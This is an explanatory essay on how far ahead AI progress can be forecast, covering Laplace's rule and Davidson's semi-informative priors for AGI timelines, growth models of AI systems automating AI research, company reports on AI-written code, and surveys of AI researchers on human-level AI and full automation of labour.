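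The population curve of 1960 is an example of a trend that ended when its conditions changed. Fisher and Severini describe an earlier one from the historian Henry Adams, who extended the doubling pattern of coal extraction to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Popper accepted conditional social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. So he could have accepted that if computing per dollar doubles every two years from the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second in the early 2090s. He would have objected to the same prediction made without that condition.

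### When superintelligence comes first

Vinge's horizon also makes it hard to date events that might come after a superintelligence. If mind uploading comes after one, minds whose behavior no forecaster can predict will do the research. They might emulate a human brain within a year or never take an interest in doing so.

The more likely superintelligence is to come first, the more this difficulty matters. Suppose a forecaster puts that likelihood at 60%, and the chance of uploading by 2125 at 50% if superintelligence does not come first. If the chance of uploading after superintelligence could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall chance of uploading by 2125 could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If superintelligence has only a 10% chance of coming first, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%.

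This view affects forecasts of automation much less. By definition, a superintelligence could do nearly all human mental work from the day it existed, so only the automation of physical work would remain in doubt.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2008) doubts that future AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He points out that, above a certain threshold, any computer can simulate any other, though perhaps much more slowly. By analogy, people could understand a history made by faster minds if they played it in slow motion. This would help historians more than forecasters, because someone who needs a thousand years to follow one year of machine thought can't predict where it will lead.

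Forecasters can sometimes predict an outcome without following the reasoning that leads to it. An amateur who could not foresee Deep Blue's moves could safely predict that it would win, because a chess program is built to win. Forecasts of mind uploading lack this basis, because nobody knows whether a superintelligence, or the people directing it, would want to upload anyone.

### Goals that lose their point

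Aaronson also argues that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. The lack of a good objection to uploading today therefore means less the further ahead one looks, though he doesn't claim to know what could make uploading look foolish. He asks whether anyone writing before 1950 described the 21st century in a way that doesn't now seem mostly quaint.

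This argument applies better to uploading than to automation. Employers have wanted labour-saving machines for centuries and will probably go on wanting them. People are interested in uploading largely because they want to live longer, and medicine might make that possible first. A forecaster can still account for the chance that people give up on uploading. If that chance is 30%, and uploading has a 50% chance of arriving by 2125 if people keep working on it, the overall chance is 35%.

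Aaronson added that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky said that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. His main point is sound, though two examples can't show that inventions that look distant are usually close. The progress of AI since 2008 also makes a wait of millennia look much less likely.

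### Events without a test

A dated prediction also needs an event that people could recognize. Fisher and Severini doubt that there is an objective way to tell when a machine has become intelligent. Computers have long outperformed people at tasks that need a lot of calculation, but the ability to understand and to judge what is relevant is much harder to measure. The term "singularity" is even vaguer, and many people who predict one never say what would show that it had failed to arrive.

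Without a test, supporters can explain away almost any result. McDonough gives the example of Marx, whose theory implied that socialist revolution would begin in the most advanced capitalist country. When it began in Russia instead, some Marxists credited Lenin's genius, although the theory held that economic forces, not talented individuals, drive history.

Forecasters can avoid this by writing down the test in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for their bet. The 69-year gap between the survey dates for HLMI and FAOL shows that the wording still matters a great deal.

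### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about society can alter what it describes because people read it and react, whereas predicting an eclipse does not change when it happens. McDonough argues that Marx helped to defeat his own prediction, since capitalists could study his account of the system's weaknesses and correct them. Fisher and Severini see the opposite danger with AI, that a prediction could help to fulfil itself. If companies and governments believe that human-level AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it first, and their competition may bring it about.

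A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten points of published probability lead to precautions that cut the chance by two points. A published forecast of 60% would be wrong, because the chance would fall to 48%. A forecast of 50% would be correct, because the precautions would reduce the chance to 50%. But the forecaster has to know how people will respond, and nobody knows that for readers several generations away.

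### Laplace's rule of succession

All these arguments are reasons for doubt, but a person in doubt can still state a probability, and some decisions depend on that probability whether or not anyone states it. A government that promises today's 20-year-olds a pension, paid from taxes on wages in the 2070s, is acting as though people will still earn wages then. It could plan better if it estimated how likely that is.

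The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the probability of an event from only how often it has happened so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the outset. After N years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is (N+1)/(N+2). The year after that it is (N+2)/(N+3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of n more failures is (N+1)/(N+n+1). The chance of success within n years is therefore:

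n/(N + n + 1)

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, which makes N = 70 in 2026. With n = 99, the chance of AGI by 2125 is 99/170, or 58%. But someone could reasonably count from 2012, when large neural networks began to overtake other methods of recognizing images, which makes N = 14 and the chance 87%. The table adds two other starting years that Davidson considers: 1800, for the industrial revolution, and 2000, when he thinks enough computing to match a brain became affordable.

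| Counting from | Years without success | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 | 10% | 30% |
| 1956 | 70 | 25% | 58% |
| 2000 | 26 | 47% | 79% |
| 2012 | 14 | 62% | 87% |

The unit of trial can matter just as much. Counting months instead of years since 1956 changes the answer for 2125 by less than one percentage point, because it multiplies past and future trials by the same factor. But if each year of one researcher's work is a trial, and the world does ten times as much AI research by 2125 as it has done so far, the chance rises to 91%. Davidson's calculation for 2036, made from the standpoint of 2020, gives 20% with calendar years and 71% with researcher-years.

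The rule's result also does not depend on how hard the goal is. Any goal that people first attempted in 1956 and have not reached gets a 58% chance of being achieved by 2125, even if it is impossible. For whole brain emulation, counting from the Oxford workshop of 2007 gives 83% by 2125, well above the median neuroscientist's estimate of 50%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson argues that the rule's main fault is its starting point. The rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years, which nobody familiar with ambitious research projects should have believed in 1956. He calls his alternative a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability held before looking at particular evidence, and this one is semi-informative because it draws on general knowledge about similar projects but not on how close AI has come to the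 goal.

He replaces the initial 50% with a smaller chance, 1/X. If Laplace's other assumptions stay the same, the formula becomes:

n/(X + N + n − 1)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. To choose X, Davidson looks at how long comparable achievements have taken. In an invented example, a quarter of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years, which implies an X of 61. His actual comparisons include technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and inventions that transformed work. He favours a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, though he considers all the arguments for this range fairly weak.

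The table applies his formula to 2125.

| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 58% | 87% |
| 1/100 | 37% | 47% |
| 1/300 | 21% | 24% |
| 1/1000 | 8% | 9% |

With a first-year chance of 1/300, the choice of starting year hardly matters. Past failure also has little effect, since 70 years without success lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. The answer depends mainly on the first-year chance, which is still a matter of judgement. But people can use the history of other technologies to argue for a particular value, which they can't do with Laplace's 50%.

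For his final estimate, Davidson combined versions that count years, researchers' work and computing power, and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. His central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036, and between 5% and 35% for 2100.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online explanation of the method, called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly state. Davidson agrees that it is unrealistic to treat research as separate, equally promising trials, but argues that this makes little difference. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the yearly chances of AGI came within a factor of two of his original ones after a few decades.

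More seriously, the method leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The systems of 2026 are far more capable, so the omission could now make the estimates too low.

### Narrow dates and wide ranges

In all of these calculations, AGI is unlikely to first arrive in any given short period. Across the eight combinations in the last table, the chance that it first arrives in the 2040s ranges from about 1% to 14%. Anyone confident of a date in that decade, as Kurzweil is about his singularity, therefore needs good evidence about what drives progress and why it will continue.

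A wide range of dates is much easier to defend. The median neuroscientist put 125 years between a 10% and a 90% chance of human emulation, which allows for surprises in either direction. The middle of that range could still be badly wrong, since ignorance gives no reason to centre it on 2125 rather than 2080 or 2250. Nor does ignorance justify certainty that nobody will emulate a human brain before 2300. That would require knowing how hard the remaining discoveries are, and by Popper's argument nobody can know that yet.

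## Whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up enough

Davidson's 2021 estimates leave out how one AI system helps people build the next. Several newer models include this process, and researchers use them to study whether AI systems that do AI research would keep accelerating progress or give it a one-time boost that fades as discoveries get harder. The answer depends on two quantities that researchers have measured only roughly, and on how long each round of improvement takes.

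### The standard model

Most of these models use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in ordinary economies:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. Researchers often measure A by how little computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance, so A doubles when a new method needs half as much.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

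growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed team of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. When software needs half the computing, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives the following, where c is a constant:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement in software raises the growth rate. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential. If r is below 1, software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

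The letter r has two meanings here, and their values can differ. In the general growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, r is the exponent on A. In the research model, r is the ratio λ/β, and the exponent on A is 1 + λ − β. If λ were 3 and β were 2, the ratio would be 1.5 and the exponent would be 2. Either number can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, because both pass 1 at the same point.

### Estimates of the two exponents

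*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to today's AI companies. Its 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less, which does not require anything to become infinite. They concentrate on software because companies can use a better program almost at once, while chip factories and data centres take years to build.

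Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. AI systems produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than current systems do.

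Chan and colleagues base λ and β on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which uses historical data from three areas of AI research. The method compares the growth rate of software quality with that of the number of researchers. If progress has been steady, the extra researchers must have just made up for the extra difficulty. If software quality doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r is 3/2, or 1.5.

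The central estimates of r in the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The average λ is 1.40 and the average β is 1.01, a ratio of about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long better software now takes to halve the computing needed for training. Within about 17 months of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

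The 90% ranges for r are wide, from 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of the three include values at which growth would slow down. The table shows the model's results for r = 0.73 and r = 2.09, the ends of the narrowest range, with β held at 1.01 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings make A 512 times as large.

| Ratio r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
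|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | 20 months | 8 years |
| 1 | 100% | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 76% | 16 days | 17 months |
| 2.09 | 47% | 7 hours | 8 months |

Even in the slowest case, which involves no explosion, software would improve 512-fold in eight years. The fastest case can't happen as calculated unless development changes completely, because a large training run now takes three months or more.

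### Reasons to doubt the estimates

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas in Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1. Perhaps some of the progress attributed to researchers had another cause, such as more computing power. If λ is really 1 and r is still 1.39, then β is 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. But if β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and progress doesn't accelerate.

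The data come from years when AI companies were adding computers very quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent gains from software may have depended on this. For example, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large savings in big training runs but much smaller savings in small ones. If companies stopped adding computers, r would probably be lower than estimates based on the historical data.

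The true r could also be higher because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use software tools. Counting researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. This could make r look too high or too low, depending on how fast those fields grew.

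The starting speed is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training speed therefore doubled about every nine months, half the pace that Chan and colleagues assume. This measure misses some kinds of progress, but using it would lengthen the 17 months to 34.

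A deeper problem is that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and calls this implausible. The paper distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers.

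If the most important tasks need a rare talent that no AI system has, running more copies of today's systems may achieve little. But the same objection can also strengthen the case for an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that if many mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, a more capable system is worth more than the model assumes. Ord adds that a model based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", since its machines become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on intelligence.

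Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on industries that grew by a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether they hold for a workforce of millions that doubles every few months. Some problems have to be solved in order, so additional researchers can't work on them all at once.

### Computing power, chips and money

AIs that do research need computers for their experiments as well as for running themselves. If testing an idea properly takes an experiment whose size is proportional to that of the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether testing requires experiments that large. Chan and colleagues observe that small experiments may reveal little about what works in a large model, although researchers already make some useful predictions from very small ones.

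*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula in which labour can only partly replace computing, the same weak-link formula that Jones and Tonetti applied to the whole economy. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. If labour accounts for half of research and σ, the ease of substitution, is 0.83, then ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast. A million times as much makes it 24 times as fast, and research can never exceed 32 times its original speed, however much labour is added.

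A thirtyfold speed-up would still fit thirty years of software progress into one, which is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. The limit is also very sensitive to σ, and at σ = 0.5 it would be only a doubling. The same essay quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how well labour can substitute for computing in AI research.

A software loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself might do so with help from other industries. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

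Cunningham and colleagues give a simple way to add up the loops. Suppose that 1% better software makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability produces 0.5% more research. The strength of that loop is the product, 0.4. Suppose also that better software directly makes further research easier, which adds 0.3. The total is 0.7, and progress accelerates only if the total exceeds 1. A further loop of 0.4, through better chips and higher profits, would bring it to 1.1. In the standard model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through AI labour adds λ, so the total is again the exponent 1 + λ − β.

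Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. It reaches a finite-time singularity within six years of full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, but it does not estimate when that automation will happen. Bottlenecks do not change the result as long as task automation advances fast enough. That condition could fail, since Chan and colleagues found no data on which research tasks are likely to stay hard to automate.

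The simulation's 5% is small compared with full automation, but it includes many kinds of work that a program can't do through a screen. A company that has automated all its programming would still need someone to install machines in a factory.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, based on judgement rather than measurement. The loops it considers more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower. In Ord's examples, a better program for organizing an AI system's work can take seconds to design, a better method of pretraining (the main stage of training) takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

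### The time each round takes

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out the same example that Yudkowsky calculated in 1996. In the example, AI systems make computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years.

Ord uses the example to show that shorter rounds, not larger improvements, produce the infinity. He calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease. A model that advances in separate rounds reaches infinity at a definite date only if two conditions hold:

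1. The times of all the rounds add up to a finite total, as 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … does.
2. The improvements add up to an unlimited gain.

A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten fast enough that their total time is finite. If each round takes half as long as the one before, there is a singularity even when every round adds the same small amount. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the gains.

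In Roodman's simplified economy, technology rises from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, because each generation adds the square of the current level. If every generation takes one year, the level after ten years is a 209-digit number, but still finite. In a smooth equation with the same feedback, dA/dt = A², each tiny gain contributes to the next immediately, and technology reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

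Ord treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case. The equation dA/dt = kA^r rules out such growth, because any exponent above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time. In practice, AI systems must be trained, tested and put to work before they can help with the next round, and the time this takes seems unlikely to shrink to zero. When Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research, their model also stopped reaching infinity, however short the delay.

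Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might have several stages. Progress would start at a speed set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a much faster exponential rate and eventually level off. If every round doubles A and the time per round falls from a year to three months, growth rises from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 16 and then stops accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and similarly finds that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration once research is fast enough. In that model, companies that share their improvements can together produce an acceleration that none of them could produce alone.

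If each round of research takes some minimum time, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still be disruptive. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, people would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

### How precisely anyone could date an explosion

Even a forecaster who knew λ and β exactly could not predict the month of the singularity. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with separate discoveries that arrive at random times and become more frequent as A rises. Starting from Chan and colleagues' values and a 4.5-month doubling time, the smooth version reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The random version gives a range of dates whose width depends on how much each discovery contributes. Li and colleagues say their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

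The table applies the formulas to four sizes of discovery. The standard deviation measures how far a typical outcome lies from the average.

| Each discovery multiplies A by | Average time to infinity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 16.4 months |

The date of the explosion is fairly predictable if progress comes from thousands of tiny improvements, because they average out, but luck matters much more if progress depends on a few big ideas. Waiting does not remove this uncertainty, which shrinks only in proportion to the time left. When each discovery doubles A, the standard deviation of the remaining time is 37% of its expected value, whether that is two years or two weeks.

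Uncertainty about the exponents has a much larger effect. In the smooth model, the time to infinity is inversely proportional to λ − β. It is 17 months if the difference is 0.39, more than five years if it is 0.1, and 54 years if it is 0.01. In that last case, if AI took over all AI research in 2028, the explosion would come in the early 2080s. If the difference could be anything down to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even for someone who is certain that an explosion will eventually happen.

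People would also find it hard to tell from inside whether an explosion had begun. Li and colleagues calculated how many discoveries an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish an accelerating process from a steady one. With discoveries of 1% each, Chan and colleagues' values and a 5% risk of error, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 130 discoveries, which would take more than six of the 17 months. The ideal observer sees every useful idea as it arrives and already knows what the two patterns look like.

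Observers see papers and product releases, and it can take a long time to find out which ones contain useful ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced, many with proofs that a computer can check. The company withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Even in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable, the number of manuscripts does not yet show how many discoveries have been made.

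### What AI companies report about themselves

Companies' own figures show that AI now does a large part of their research work. Chan and colleagues, citing Anthropic's publications, report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

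The rise from 1% to 26% in five months does not measure how much faster progress has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the same staff would finish about 35% more work. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which fits this calculation.

The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret. Developers often write more code when writing it takes less effort, and the most difficult decisions in research may take only a few lines. Chan and colleagues themselves cite evidence that high scores on programming tests do not always lead to higher productivity in real work.

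OpenAI measures how long its coding agents run. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs. In mid-August 2026, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organization. The number of experiments had also grown, and staff were delegating more complex tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that more computing power could explain part of this, and that people still have to steer the work. Because agent-workdays measure only running time, an agent that spends the day on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that finds an important improvement.

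GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, still failed some debugging tasks in the company's evaluation. The tasks came from OpenAI's own research, and experienced researchers can complete them in hours or days. Such failures matter a great deal if a person has to find and correct each one before the work can continue.

The companies choose what to measure and when to publish it, and outsiders can rarely repeat the measurements.

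### What outside researchers have found

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare current AI with the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents became available.

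Because the gains compound, ten points at 9% each would make research 2.4 times as productive, while ten points at 15% each would make it 4 times as productive. On this estimate, AI research is still below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. They call the figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is also only partly independent, because it relies on AI engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI. Engineers can misjudge this, and their working faster does not necessarily speed up discoveries.

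Tests of complete research projects have had mixed results. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

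Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the result suggests that good engineering does not guarantee good research. If people must provide the judgement, the number of people still limits progress, and E does not rise in proportion to A.

Chan and colleagues expect this to change soon. METR measures the length of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extend this trend and find that AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. That is far beyond the range of METR's test, whose longest tasks take people about 16 hours. The projection also can't show whether AI will choose worthwhile projects.

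Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They generally agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but researchers at universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about the newest systems, or they may be more inclined to believe in the work they have chosen. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

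### The measurement that would settle most of the dispute

The most useful measurement would be how much faster software improves when AI does more of the research and computing stays the same. Historical data can't provide this, because the number of researchers and the supply of computers grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for experiments. A company could give comparable research teams the same computing budget but different amounts of AI labour, or AI systems of different ability, and compare the improvements each team found. If it repeated the experiment with each new generation of models, it would learn whether the feedback was getting stronger and whether more computing could have explained the gains.

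Only the companies can do this at the scale of their largest models. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish, at the least, how fast their software is becoming more efficient and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also ask how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord would add the time it takes to produce each new generation of AI, especially the main stages of training. If better AI made each generation's research more productive but training still took three months, progress could speed up greatly without its rate approaching infinity.

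A gain above the threshold in such an experiment would be good evidence that progress was about to accelerate. It would not show how long the acceleration would last, because r must fall below 1 at some point before software reaches its physical limits, and nobody knows how far away that point is. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth towards infinity. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue in that pattern forever without producing a singularity.

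## How soon machines could do all human work

Faster AI research would not by itself put robots into hospitals and onto building sites. Forecasts of automation also tend to merge the claims that machines could do all human work, that employers will use them for it, and that people will stop working. Each can be true while the next is false, because employers may not buy a machine that could do a job, and people who lose one job to a machine may find another.

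### Keynes, Simon, and Frey and Osborne

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known prediction about people working less. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he expected people in the richer countries to be four to eight times as well off within a century and, as a result, to work about 15 hours a week. He was right about income. American income per person has grown by an average of 2% a year since 1870, a rate that produces a 6.7-fold increase over the 96 years to 2026. But American private-sector employees still work about 34 hours a week on average, because people took much of the gain as goods and services, and some of it as longer schooling and retirement.

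Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He didn't expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would move to the work where machines had the smallest advantage. He was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do. In 1985 computers could not drive through traffic or hold an ordinary conversation.

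In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne calculated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerization, meaning a probability above 70%. With the help of machine-learning specialists, they first judged whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on nine characteristics such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.

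Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over in an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They did not estimate how many employers would replace their staff, but many newspapers reported the 47% figure as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. American payrolls have since grown from about 136 million jobs to nearly 160 million. This growth doesn't refute the 47%, but hardly anything could, since the figure has no firm deadline.

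A bigger weakness is that Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, even though most jobs include some tasks that are easy to automate and some that are hard. In 2016, researchers working for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks of individual workers and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Even so, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes Frey and Osborne's framework as still the standard baseline for deciding which occupations are exposed to automation.

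### Four surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was the third in a series of four. The organizers invite people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% probability.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
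| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the newest round, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its dates. The organizers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when the results appeared, so they predate the AI systems of 2026.

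Low response rates can bias the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organizers offered every participant $50, partly to attract people with no special interest in the future of AI. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as others to take part, but most other groups replied at similar rates. Neither the payment nor the response rates can show whether people who expect rapid progress were more likely to answer. A bias in the other direction is also likely. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

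The forecast date for HLMI has come closer in every round, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in December 2024. The date for FAOL first moved 28 years later and then 66 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, moved only one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48. The researchers surveyed had hardly changed their minds about the next decade, so the later dates seem to depend only loosely on what they expect AI to do soon.

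### Two definitions of nearly the same state

Since jobs consist of tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should bring full automation of labor (FAOL) with it. Yet in all four rounds, the forecast date for FAOL was 56 to 104 years later than the date for HLMI. The organizers asked different researchers the two questions, choosing them at random, so one group is unlikely to have known much more than the other.

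Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that no major disaster would interrupt scientific work. Before answering, the FAOL group alone had to give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

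The possibility of disaster can't explain much of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, puts the chance of HLMI by 2110 at 80% and the chance of FAOL by then at 50%. Disasters alone could account for the difference only if researchers expected about a three-in-eight chance that one would stop the work before then. On a separate question about the worst outcome, human extinction or something similar caused by AI, their median answer was 5%.

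The order of the questions seems a better explanation. People who have just tried to think of the last job a machine could take over, perhaps midwife or diplomat, have a difficult case in mind when they are asked about all jobs. People who read only the phrase "every task" may think of typical tasks instead. This would make the HLMI date too early, the FAOL date too late, or both.

Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider feasibility only. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes a similar mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The word "labor" may suggest employment, and a respondent who thought of hospitals and law courts actually replacing their staff would give a later year.

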